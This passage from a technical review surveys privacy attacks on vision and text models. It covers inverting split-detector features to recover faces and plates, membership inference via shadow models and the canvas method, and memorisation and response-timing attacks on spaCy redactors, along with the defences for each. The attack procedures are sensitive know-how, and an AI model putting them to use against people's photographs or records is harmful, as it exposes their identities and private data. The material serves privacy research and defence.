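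These tests are more informative than the usual measure of reconstruction quality, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the average squared error over all pixels. Higher values mean smaller errors, and at 20 decibels (dB) the typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range. Azizian and Bajić show that PSNR is a poor measure of privacy. Adding noise everywhere except the face and number plate gave a PSNR of 28.0 dB and left both clear, while adding noise only to the face and plate gave 41.4 dB and obscured both. Their earlier paper, *Privacy-Preserving Feature Coding for Machines* (Azizian and Bajić, 2022), measured privacy only by PSNR and a variant that emphasises edges.

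### Training the features to resist reconstruction

Their defence is an adversarial autoencoder, a pair of small networks inserted at the split. The encoder, on the camera, compresses the 192 channels to 64. The decoding half, on the server, restores 192 channels for the rest of YOLOv5m, whose weights stay frozen. During training, a separate reconstruction network plays the attacker. The autoencoder learns by minimising

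L = L_detection + w_c L_compression − w_r L_reconstruction

The minus sign rewards the autoencoder for making the attacker's reconstruction worse. The weights w_c and w_r set the importance of small file size and poor reconstruction, respectively, relative to accurate detection. The reconstruction loss gives extra weight to edges, where brightness changes sharply, because details such as facial features depend on them. The method resembles the adversarial censoring that Song and Shmatikov tested, but here the attacker tries to recover the whole picture instead of one attribute.

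After this training, Azizian and Bajić trained a decoder on the finished features and repeated the attack. Face recognition fell below 21% and plate reading to almost 0%. They put the cost at less than one point of detection accuracy. On a stricter detection score that they list with their code, in *ppa-code* (Azizian and Bajić, 2024), the cost was between 0.9 and 1.5 points for these versions with w_c = 0:

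| Features sent to the server | Detection mAP | PSNR of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer-5 features | 43.7 | 20.3 dB |
| Autoencoder without an opponent | 42.9 | 21.9 dB |
| Adversarial autoencoder, w_r = 0.5 | 42.8 | 18.7 dB |
| Adversarial autoencoder, w_r = 2 | 42.2 | 17.6 dB |
| The same, without the extra weight on edges | 42.7 | 19.9 dB |

Sending a third as many numbers does not protect the picture by itself, since the autoencoder without an opponent gave the clearest reconstructions, at 21.9 dB. The original features must allow at least that score, because an attacker who has them could apply the same encoder and decoder. Their listed baseline score of 20.3 dB is lower because the decoder was poorly trained. Reconstruction scores therefore depend on the quality of the attack as well as on what the features contain.

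Azizian and Bajić plot the face recognition accuracy for unprotected features but do not state it as a number. Their plots show that the defence lowers it at comparable detection accuracy. They also show that compressing the picture itself protects faces less well, probably because compression harms detection more than face recognition.

### Whether 21% counts as protection

At 21% accuracy, the attack would correctly match about 1,570 of the 7,484 queries, roughly 350 times the four or five expected from random guessing.

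Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, consider almost the same accuracy a serious leak. They trained a decoder to reconstruct faces from an image classifier's features, then matched the reconstructions to a gallery. A decoder might succeed by memorising a typical picture of each person in its training data, so they also tested it on people it had never been trained on. For those people, the match was correct 20.8% of the time, about 44 times chance. A leak can do harm at a lower multiple of chance, but by this measure the protected YOLOv5m features could leak far more.

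For an employer with eight night-shift workers, the accuracy could be much higher than 21%, because there are fewer people to confuse. If the similarity scores for right and wrong matches follow two bell curves of equal width, an attack that is right 21% of the time among 1,680 people would be right about 84% of the time among eight. If instead a fifth of the reconstructions were perfectly recognizable and the rest useless, the attack would be right about 31% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

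The plate result is much better evidence of protection than the face result. Azizian and Bajić fine-tuned the plate reader on reconstructed pictures so it could adapt to their flaws, and it still failed. They didn't fine-tune MagFace, the face recognition model, but an attacker could, or could train the decoder on portraits instead of everyday scenes. The two percentages also measure different tasks, since the plate reader had to produce the characters rather than choose from a short list.

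A better decoder might recover more from the same features. *Crafter* (2024) warns that defences trained against a simulated opponent fail when attackers adapt. Ren and colleagues tested two other defences on early ResNet-50 features. One added noise and trained the network to reveal less about its input, and the other suppressed some of the features. The share of reconstructions showing a recognizable object fell from 71.3% to 62.2% and 59.0%, respectively. Nobody appears to have tried these newer attacks on Azizian and Bajić's autoencoder.

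In other ways the test favoured the attacker. The photographs are close-ups, while a camera above a shop door might capture a face only 24 pixels wide. Layer 5 produces as many numbers as the picture contains, so the features could still hold the whole face, but there would be less detail to recover. The test was also closed-set, so it did not measure false matches with strangers.

### Inversion at later layers

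Azizian and Bajić recommend splitting the detector as deep as the camera's hardware allows, since later features contain less information about the picture. Ren and colleagues measured how quickly reconstructions get worse as the split moves deeper. They ran a classifier on each reconstruction to test whether the object was still recognizable, and used a language model's descriptions of the original and the reconstruction to judge whether both showed the same main object.

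| Features inverted | PSNR | Classifier correct | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stage 1 | 30.0 dB | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, stage 2 | 29.7 dB | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50, stage 3 | 26.3 dB | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-50, stage 4 | 20.3 dB | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| YOLO11n detector, layer 8 | 20.9 dB | 23.6% | 23.9% |

ResNet-50 loses little information until its last stage. Reconstructions from late in the YOLO11n detector's backbone still show the right kind of object about a quarter of the time. But telling a lighthouse from a router requires much less detail than telling two people's faces apart, and Ren and colleagues did not test face identification.

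A camera that ran the network up to layer 8 would have to send the server earlier, finer feature maps as well as layer 8's output, because the detector's neck needs them. An attacker could invert those earlier maps instead, so moving the split between camera and server deeper into the backbone protects little as long as the server still needs the early maps.

Removing most of the features doesn't necessarily prevent reconstruction either. Hoefler and colleagues kept only the largest 5% of the features from a middle layer, then discarded their values. This left a map of where the largest features had been, which needs at most 0.29 bits per feature instead of 16. They scored reconstructions by structural similarity, where 1 means identical to the original. On small everyday pictures, the score fell from 0.559 with all features to 0.428 with the map alone, while a map with random positions gave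 0.142.

In this test, a white-box attacker, who searched for a picture that would produce the same map, scored only 0.059. The trained decoder did far better because it had learned from examples which maps go with which pictures. A developer who tried only the white-box attack would have wrongly concluded that the map was safe.

The YOLO tracker compares a single vector for each detected person, which contains far less spatial detail than a full map. No one appears to have published a test of inverting such vectors from a detector. The nearest evidence is from *On the Importance of Encrypting Deep Features*, which reports that attackers with only people's feature vectors and the ability to query a re-ID model could infer sensitive information. It tested both guessing personal attributes and reconstructing the data. But re-ID models are trained to preserve differences between people, so their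 vectors are probably easier to exploit than a detector's.

### Invented faces

When features don't determine every detail of a picture, a decoder has to average the possibilities or choose one. Suppose two equally common pictures produce the same features, and one pixel has brightness 40 in the first and 200 in the second. A decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs the average, 120, and averaging like this across a whole face blurs it.

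Newer decoders produce one possible picture. Perera and colleagues first predict an average picture, how uncertain each part of it is, and which nearby details vary together. They then draw a random starting point from the range of pictures these predictions describe and use a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion to turn it into a sharp picture, guided by the features at every step.

Sharper reconstructions can be far more useful even when PSNR barely changes. Perera and colleagues tested Ren and colleagues' decoder on ConvNeXt, an image classifier. Adding the decoder's generative step raised PSNR only from 21.79 to 21.86 dB, but when a second model outlined objects in the reconstructions, its mAP rose from 29.4 to 62.7. Azizian and Bajić's decoder had no generative step, which is another reason to treat their 21% figure as the result of one attack.

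A generator can also produce a convincing face that belongs to nobody in the original picture. *TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed pictures from the features of CLIP, a general image encoder. A face detector found a face in 70.2% of them, but the faces resembled the original people barely more than chance would predict. A reconstructed face is therefore poor evidence of who was in the original picture unless tests on known people have shown that the generator preserves identity.

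Repeated sampling can partly check which details of a reconstructed face come from the detector's features. Perera and colleagues' decoder produces a different picture from each random starting point. If the shape of the nose changes from one picture to the next, the features did not determine it. If it stays the same, it may come from the features, or the generator may tend to produce that shape regardless of the features.

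Features can contain identity information even when a decoder reconstructs the wrong face from them, as George and colleagues showed with a CLIP probe. The decoder has to recreate the entire face, while a probe can use whatever distinguishes one person from another.

### Comparison with face recognition embeddings

A person's face is easier to reconstruct recognizably from a face recognition model's features than from a detector's. Recognition models produce embeddings, short vectors that leave out much of the photograph but are trained to preserve what identifies the person. A generator can therefore make up the background and lighting and still produce the right face. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes one such generator, Arc2Face, which creates faces from the embeddings of the ArcFace recognition model. According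 to the same paper, the latest reconstructions reliably pass face verification, which tests whether two pictures show the same person.

Features from inside a face recognition model carry a similar risk. *DecoyFace* (2026), which proposes a defence for split face recognition, concludes from earlier attacks that such features are enough to recover identifiable faces. Recognition training selects for identity. A detector's early features can also support recognition because they retain much of the picture. Its late features may not, since they need not retain that detail and detection training need not select for identity.

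Some attacks on face recognition do not need the embedding. The 2025 paper describes attackers who submit a picture, receive a score for its similarity to an enrolled person, and keep adjusting the picture to raise that score. A person detector has no such score for any individual.

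## Whether detectors and redactors remember the people in their training data

A model's weights can expose people whose photographs or documents the developer used for training, whereas feature inversion exposes people a camera has just filmed. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models* (Park and Kang, 2020) showed that an attacker could tell a detector's training pictures from other pictures better than by guessing, though only slightly better for a detector trained on pedestrians. The evidence on text redaction is stronger. In *Unintended Memorization and Timing Attacks in Named Entity Recognition Models*, Ali, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) could pick out a password that had appeared only once in a redaction model's training data.

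### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) traces it to genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that published statistics about a database could reveal whether it contained a particular person's genome. Membership inference is now the de facto standard for measuring how much models leak, according to Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*.

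Membership in a training set can be sensitive by itself. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that Anna's record was used learns that she has the disease. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) argues that European law would treat membership as personal data, however trivial it seemed to the person concerned.

The attack works because models often behave differently on examples they trained on, usually by giving more confident answers. An outsider doesn't know what this difference looks like for a given model, since the developer keeps the training data private. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this problem with shadow models, which are imitations whose training data the attacker knows:

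1. Collect data similar to the target model's training data.
2. Train several shadow models, each on part of the data, in the same way as the target.
3. Run each shadow model on records it trained on and on records it did not, and label its outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train an attack model to predict the label from the output.
5. Run the target model on Anna's record and give its output to the attack model.

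Shokri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular record was in a model's training data. They attacked models that Google's and Amazon's online services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's models and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. For hospital discharge records, its accuracy was above 70%.

The strongest later attacks train hundreds of shadow models. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced these with a few models that closely copy the target's behaviour, and reported better results with less than 5% of the computation.

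### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 photographs, and a developer used 100 of them for training. These two attacks are invented:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs flagged | 70% | 10% |
| Other photographs flagged | 30% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy on the two groups | 70% | 55% |
| Correct flags | 70 | 10 |
| False flags | 2,970 | 10 |

Attack A has better average accuracy than Attack B, but only 2.3% of the photographs it flags were in the training data, compared with half of those Attack B flags. A person who wants to prove that a company used her photograph needs an attack like B.

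Researchers increasingly report an attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate. This is the share of training records the attack finds when it wrongly flags, for example, at most 0.1% of other records. In *SoK*, Niu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) use this as one of ten measures in a benchmark of 15 attacks. They also note that some well-known attacks have very low precision, the share of flagged records that were in the training data. On common test sets, three attacks had precisions of 51.7%, 50.5% and 50.01%.

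### Attacks on object detectors

Shokri and colleagues' attack model takes a fixed list of class probabilities, but a detector returns a varying number of boxes. Park and Kang therefore turned the boxes into a picture, which they call the canvas method:

1. Set the detector to return almost all its candidate boxes, including the overlapping ones it would normally discard.
2. Start with a black canvas of 300 × 300 pixels.
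3. Draw a square of fixed size at the centre of each box, with brightness −log(1 − s), where s is the box's confidence score.
4. Train an image classifier on canvases from a shadow detector, labelled "in" or "out".
5. Apply the classifier to canvases from the target detector.

The canvas contains none of the original photograph. The attack relies on the detector producing more consistent and confident boxes for pictures it trained on. The logarithm makes differences between high scores visible. A score of 0.9 gives a brightness of 2.30, and a score of 0.9999 gives 9.21.

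Park and Kang tested two detector designs, SSD and Faster R-CNN, using three datasets. PASCAL VOC has everyday photographs of 20 kinds of object, including people. INRIA has photographs of pedestrians, and SynthText has scenes with artificial text added. The attack score below is the average of the accuracy on training pictures and on other pictures, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector and data | Detection mAP, training pictures | Detection mAP, new pictures | Attack score |
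|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, VOC, mirroring only | 92.27 | 59.27 | 89.90% |
| SSD, VOC | 90.27 | 74.25 | 71.02% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 90.20 | 71.80 | 67.34% |
| SSD, SynthText | 90.84 | 88.45 | 66.90% |
| SSD, INRIA pedestrians | 90.90 | 88.20 | 62.95% |

The first detector trained on pictures altered only by mirroring. The others also trained on versions with changed colours, crops and sizes, which made the VOC detector better at detection and much harder to attack. On SynthText, the attack still scored 66.90%, even though the detector's scores on training and new pictures differed by only 2.4 points.

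The INRIA test is the closest to a visitor counter, but its result is weaker than it first appears. Park and Kang also report a plain accuracy of 71.40%, but 307 of the 451 test pictures were training pictures, so labelling every picture as a training picture would score 68.07%. Their two figures imply that the attack correctly identified 265 of the 307 training pictures but also wrongly flagged 87 of the other 144, or 60%.

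The detector's training should have encouraged memorisation, because the detector processed each of the 307 pictures about 2,600 times over 100,000 training steps of eight pictures each. A commercial detector trains on far more pictures and repeats each one far less often.

Some of the INRIA result may come from differences between the dataset's published training and test sets rather than from memorisation. For both the target and the shadow detector, Park and Kang took the "in" pictures from the training set and the "out" pictures from the test set, so the attack could have learned any difference between the two sets, such as how many people appear in each picture. Training a second detector on the test set would have checked this, because an attack that detects memorisation should then label the test pictures "in" and the training pictures "out".

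Park and Kang also tried attacks in which the shadow detector was trained on a different dataset from the target. They considered the attacks between VOC and INRIA successful, but the one trained on VOC was only 68.36% accurate on INRIA, almost the same as always answering "in".

Later attacks seem to have focused on image classifiers. In *Membership Inference Test*, Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2026) describe an audit of object detection, but the networks they tested only classify small pictures. They assumed that the developer gives the auditor access to the model, so they needed no shadow models. Using pictures they knew were inside or outside the training data, they trained a separate network to recognize training pictures from the classifier's internal features. Its precision was 70% to 80%.

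*LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) also assumes access to the model's internals. For each candidate picture, the method creates a new picture designed to magnify the difference between how the model processes training pictures and others. Existing attacks identified many more training pictures at low false positive rates when they used these new pictures. Anyone who downloads an open detector has this access, but nobody appears to have tested the method on one.

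Detectors in cars may need particular attention, because developers train some vision models to withstand deliberately altered pictures. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this training makes membership inference easier, and more robust models leak more about which pictures were in their training data.

### From a photograph to a person

An attacker who tests whether a detector trained on a particular photograph of Anna already has that photograph, and learns only that the developer had it too. To test whether the detector trained on any photograph of her, the attacker could use a new photograph, taken years later, and would learn that Anna was in the training data without having any of that data.

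Park and Kang tested only photographs, but their attack could still provide evidence about a person if the attacker had many of the training photographs. At the INRIA rates, it would flag about 17 of 20 training photographs of Anna, compared with 12 of 20 photographs of someone the detector had not trained on. This difference would be useful only if the attack's errors on different photographs were largely independent.

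Tests of whether a person was in the training data have mostly targeted recognition models. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (Öztürk and Marcel, 2026) lists earlier attacks on re-ID, face recognition and speaker recognition, but none on person detectors. Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 face recognition models, varying the network, the loss, the length of training and the number of people.

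Their method requires at least two pictures of a person and the model's embeddings of them. Face recognition training pulls each training person's embeddings together, so those people may form tighter clusters than strangers. The simplest measure is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a person's k pictures:

s̄ = [2 / (k(k − 1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where eᵢ is the embedding of picture i. If Anna's three pictures have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, her score is 0.8. Öztürk and Marcel calculated three other measures of the clusters and also trained a small network to combine all four. The AUC values below are the chance that a random training person scores higher than a random outsider from the same collection. They cover nine combinations of network and loss after the longest training.

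| People in training data | AUC, best single measure | AUC, four measures combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

A model trained on 1,000 people reveals almost perfectly who they were, while one trained on 100,000 reveals much less. Longer training made people in the training data easier to tell apart from others, but the choice of network or loss had little effect.

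The test's pictures of people from the training data apparently included the same pictures used in training. If so, the test shows that an attacker who has those pictures can tell that the people in them were in the training data. It does not show that an attacker could do this with new photographs of the same people.

Öztürk and Marcel also estimated how much a poor comparison can exaggerate the result. Photographs from different angles have less similar embeddings, whether or not the model trained on the person. For models trained on 100,000 people, they estimate that using people outside the training data who were photographed partly in profile would raise the AUC by 0.26, more than the 0.21 by which the real signal exceeded chance. Lower picture quality would add 0.22.

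Person detectors probably reveal less about who was in their training data, because detection training doesn't reward a model for producing similar features for two pictures of the same person. A detector may still memorise unusual photographs, but there is no obvious reason for the tight clusters that Öztürk and Marcel measured to form around the people in its training data.

### What memorisation means for text

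A text redactor has to find names that are already in its input, so its features must depend on the words there. It would not be surprising if a probe recovered "Anna" from those features. It is more important to know whether someone with access to the redactor can learn which names and other strings were in its training documents.

Many redactors use named entity recognition (NER), in which a model labels words as people, places or other categories, and the software removes the chosen categories. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) includes spaCy, a widely used open NER library, in a comparison of four designs for removing personal details before text reaches a language model. The simplest design uses only fixed patterns, such as the format of a phone number, and has no trained weights that could memorise anyone. Two others also use patterns for details like phone numbers, but use a trained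 model for names.

Ali and colleagues studied a company that takes a public spaCy model, continues training it on private documents, and sells access to the result. A customer, who could be an attacker, submits text and receives a label and a confidence score for each word or phrase.

In the simplest experiment, researchers continued training the model on one sentence, "Alice's secret is" followed by a password. They then gave the model the same sentence with each of 2,000 candidate passwords and ranked the candidates by the model's confidence that they were secrets. They did this for ten passwords, with 48 runs each. The real password ranked first after fewer than ten passes through the training data.

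When Ali and colleagues hid one secret among about 2,500 documents, the model still memorised it, though more slowly than when it was trained on a single sentence. This was true of passwords, credit card numbers, phone numbers and internet addresses. The model's accuracy on new documents was still improving, so memorisation did not require overfitting in the usual sense.

The attacker can sometimes find a password that is not on the candidate list, because of how spaCy represents words. spaCy combines four features of each word: a normalised spelling, the first character, the last three characters and the pattern of uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits. For "Anna", these are "anna", "A", "nna" and "Xxxx". Candidates that shared more of these features with the real password tended to rank higher, so an attacker could start with the best candidate and improve it one change at a time.

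### Medical records

Ali and colleagues then trained the model on 785 patient reports and used 511 others for comparison. They tested whether its confidence scores could separate locations, contact details and ID numbers in the training reports from those in the other reports. The AUC was highest for locations, between 0.7 and 0.8, and lowest for ID numbers, at 0.6. These AUCs are moderate, and without the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, they don't show whether an attacker could confidently identify any patient.

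Most of the memorisation happened late in training. The attack's AUC rose sharply only once accuracy on new reports had begun to level off, so stopping earlier might have prevented much of the memorisation with little loss of accuracy. The attack also worked better on categories with fewer examples, both for contact details and for passwords that the researchers added to the reports. A company that trains a redactor on a rare type of identifier therefore puts the few people in its examples at greater risk.

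The attacker also needed to know the sentence around the secret. When Ali and colleagues placed passwords in four different sentences during training and queried them in a fifth, the AUC fell to about 0.5, the same as chance. They argue that attackers can often guess the sentence, since texts such as automatic password-reset emails use standard wording.

An earlier study of medical redaction by Seyedi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They used shadow models to attack a different NER system, NeuroNER, and could not tell its training records from other records. The two studies used different models and attacks, so both results could be right.

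### Reading the training words from response times

Ali and colleagues' second attack uses only the time the model takes to answer, not its labels or scores. spaCy stores text features of the words it has processed in a table called the vocabulary. When a query contains a new word, spaCy takes extra time to add that word's features to the table.

To test this, the researchers generated 5,000 random passwords and continued training the model on 2,000 of them. They then timed queries for those 2,000 and for 2,000 of the others. In one version of spaCy, a training password took 2.08 milliseconds on average, compared with 2.44 for a new one. Across the versions tested, the AUC was at least 0.99. This attack doesn't require knowing the surrounding sentence.

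The passwords were easier to test for than names would be. A common name such as Anna is probably already in the public model's vocabulary, so a fast answer would reveal nothing about the private documents. A rare surname would be more exposed. The service also adds the words in customers' queries to its vocabulary, so a fast answer could mean another customer had recently submitted the name.

A difference of 0.36 milliseconds could also be hard to measure over the internet, where delays vary by much more. An attacker could average several measurements, but the first query adds the word to the vocabulary. Ali and colleagues found that the attack still worked on the second and third queries, with AUCs of at least 0.82, so something besides the vocabulary must also affect the timing.

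Someone who has the model's files may not need timing. Ali and colleagues checked their results on the public model by reading the strings in its vocabulary. A company that publishes a model trained on private documents could therefore also publish some of the words in those documents. This risk comes from the software around the neural network and would remain even if the network's weights had memorised nothing.

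Both problems have simple partial solutions. A developer can stop spaCy from adding words to the vocabulary during training, or delay fast answers so that all queries take about the same time. In Ali and colleagues' test, the delay made the timing attack no better than guessing. Replacing real addresses and phone numbers in the training data with invented ones made the confidence attack about as accurate as guessing, but the redactor became much worse at finding real addresses and phone numbers.

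### Names in public models

Xia, Sedova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition*, tested six publicly available NER models trained on CoNLL-2003, a collection of news stories with labelled names. They took 1,651 names from Wikidata, a public database, that appear in the stories and 1,651 that do not.

Researchers took names from the models' training data and names from outside it, and placed them in 400 sentences written by ChatGPT, such as "What project is MASK working on?", replacing "MASK" with each name. For each sentence, they calculated how often a model was more confident about a training name than about an outside name. Guessing would give 50%. They chose the best sentence for each model using half the names and tested it on the other half, where the scores ranged from 69.3% to 75.1%. For one model,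 the best and worst sentences differed by 16 percentage points, so a test with a single sentence can greatly underestimate the difference between the two groups of names.

But the difference may not come from memorisation. People in the news are probably better known than people picked at random from Wikidata, and their names may be more typical of the names these models encounter. The news names may also have appeared more often in the general text on which the underlying language models were first trained. Xia and colleagues did not test a comparable NER model trained on different stories, which would have shown how much of the difference remained without CoNLL-2003.

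Some of their results suggest that the names differ in other ways. After they removed words from one sentence to make it less effective, one model scored the training name higher in only 44.5% of pairs. Memorisation should not make a model less confident about names it trained on, so something else about the two groups must affect the scores. The sentences were also newly written, whereas Ali and colleagues' attack failed when the sentence was new.

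Evidence on newer redactors is scarce. *PRvL* (2025), a study of large language models as redactors, notes that few researchers have connected memorisation tests to redaction. Large language models can write text as well as label it, so an attacker might get them to produce training data directly. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested that risk in models that were not redactors. Further training on a small set of pathology reports reduced the total personal information the models produced but increased their memorisation of names.

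### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect a model. Park and Kang use the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let A be a training method that includes some randomness. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the model would probably have turned out much the same without Anna's photograph. The term δ, which is usually tiny, allows for an exception.

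This directly limits membership inference. Let S be all the models for which an attack would answer that Anna's photograph was in the training data. If it was, the probability of S is the attack's true positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than 0.27% of training records. Once ε reaches 6.9, e^ε is about 1,000, so the formula sets practically no limit at that false positive rate.

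The usual training method makes two changes to each step. It calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change larger than a set limit. It then adds random noise to the total. Park and Kang applied this to an SSD detector trained on VOC:

| Training | Detection mAP, new pictures | Attack accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.25 | 71.07% | No limit |
| With more noise | 67.30 | 50.45% | 387,000,000 |

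The noise made the attack no better than guessing and lowered detection accuracy by seven points. But an ε of 387 million gives no practical privacy guarantee, so the result shows only that this particular attack failed, and a stronger one might succeed. With a tenth as much noise, the attack was still 68.68% accurate.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each photograph is a record and Anna appears in 20, the limit for all 20 together is 20ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 for one photograph but e² ≈ 7.4 for all 20. To protect Anna as a person, the developer has to treat all her photographs as one record, which requires knowing which ones show her. A detector's training data normally doesn't identify the people in each photograph.

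Even a very strong privacy guarantee would not stop a model from telling apart people who were not in its training data. Shokri and colleagues distinguish what a model reveals about its training members from what it reveals about people in general. If a medical model learns that a visible trait predicts a disease, anyone can apply that knowledge to people whose records the developer never had. Similarly, a network can learn which visual details distinguish people without depending much on any single photograph.

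Nguyen and colleagues' object-search experiment is an extreme case, because the network they trained from scratch had almost no people to memorise but could still find a person again within a video clip. Differential privacy could protect the people whose photographs a developer used to train a visitor counter, but someone could still use the counter's features to link Anna's visits on Monday and Tuesday.

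## What a successful identity probe proves

To test whether a detector's features can tell people apart, researchers usually train a probe on them. If the probe succeeds, someone with the same features and similar labelled pictures could identify the same people. But its success does not prove that the detector's training produced the identity information, or that the detector uses it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found that a probe recovered the position, size and skin colour of cartoon faces about as well from an untrained network as from a trained one.

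### How a linear probe works

To name one of K people from a feature vector z, a linear probe computes a score for each person and turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(Az + b)

The matrix A has one row of weights per person, b has one number per person, and softmax makes the results positive and scales them to add up to 1. For eight night-shift workers and 512 features, the probe has 8 × 512 + 8 = 4,104 weights. Training and scoring take four steps:

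1. Run labelled pictures through the network without changing its weights, and store the features from one layer.
2. Set some of the pictures aside for testing.
3. Adjust A and b to raise the probability of the right person in the other pictures.
4. Count how often the most probable name is right in the test pictures.

The score's meaning depends on how the researcher divides the pictures in step 2. If frames from one evening end up on both sides, the probe may identify Anna from the desk behind her. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* when they trained a probe to tell the sex of 13 polar bears. Two of the zoos had only females, so the probe could do well by recognizing the zoo. Testing it on a zoo it had not trained on removed the shortcut but left only two test bears.

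### Checking what the probe has learned by itself

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with probes that assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word, using features from the language model ELMo. Hewitt and Liang also created a control task in which each word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always have tag 17. A probe can do well on this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They call the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

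| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on parts of speech, but 21.6 points more accurate on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's features encode grammar.

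*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, still recommends this check, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for a control task is one that only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48% on random tags. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it the best.

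The control task needs a different design for identity because a name is already an arbitrary label for a person, much as a random tag is for a word. A probe that learned random labels for people and applied them correctly to new pictures would have to tell those people apart, so its success would be more evidence of identity information rather than a warning.

A better control targets a known shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have scored well just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning each example came from. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among examples from the same position, then subtracted the control probes' scores. A similar control for an employer's probe could shuffle the workers' names among pictures from the same camera and hour. If the real probe were right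 80% of the time and the control probe 55%, place and time could explain 55 percentage points. The other 25 would have to come from something else, such as the workers' appearance.

### Usable information

Later layers cannot contain more information about identity than earlier ones, yet Schwartz and colleagues found that a linear probe named people more accurately from later layers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain such results by counting only the information that a chosen set of predictors can use. Let V be that set, for example all linear probes. If P is the person and Z the features, the usable information is

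I_V(Z → P) = H_V(P) − H_V(P|Z)

H_V(P|Z) is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best predictor in V gives to the right person. H_V(P) is the same average for the best predictor that ignores the features. With eight equally common workers, H_V(P) is 3 bits. If the best linear probe always gives the right worker a probability of one half, H_V(P|Z) is 1 bit, so the usable information is 2 bits.

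Suppose a layer has two features, each either +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. In Anna's pictures the signs match, and in Ben's they differ. The features determine who is in the picture, but the linear probe with the lowest log loss gives each name a probability of one half, so the information it can use is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two features, the result is +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, and a linear probe can use the full bit, even though the multiplication adds no information.

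A small nonlinear probe could do the multiplication itself. Larger probes can therefore extract more, provided they have enough labelled pictures to train on. If V contained every possible function, the usable information would equal the mutual information, which in an early layer is nearly everything in the photograph. The probe would then be a complete face recognition model that takes features instead of pixels as input.

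An identity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the probe and the amount of labelled data. Song and Shmatikov's attack model had two hidden layers and about 114,000 weights. A linear probe for the same 64 features and 500 people would have 32,500. They did not report a linear probe's accuracy, so their result doesn't show how much of the identity information was easy to extract.

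### What a random network provides for free

Even a linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. When the weights are random, each feature is a different random function of the picture, and a weighted sum of enough features can approximate almost any smooth property of the picture. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this in which the number of features needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed average squared error.

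In a first simulation with two hidden numbers, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network with about 100 features, as it did from a trained one.

The next test used DINOv3, a general image encoder with 768 features, on cartoon scenes containing four people and two animals. A probe predicted where each figure stood. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in position that it predicted, so 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.91 on the trained network and 0.66 on an untrained copy. A linear probe on the pictures, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, scored 0.995. The positions were so easy to extract that a high score was poor evidence that the network had learned to represent them.

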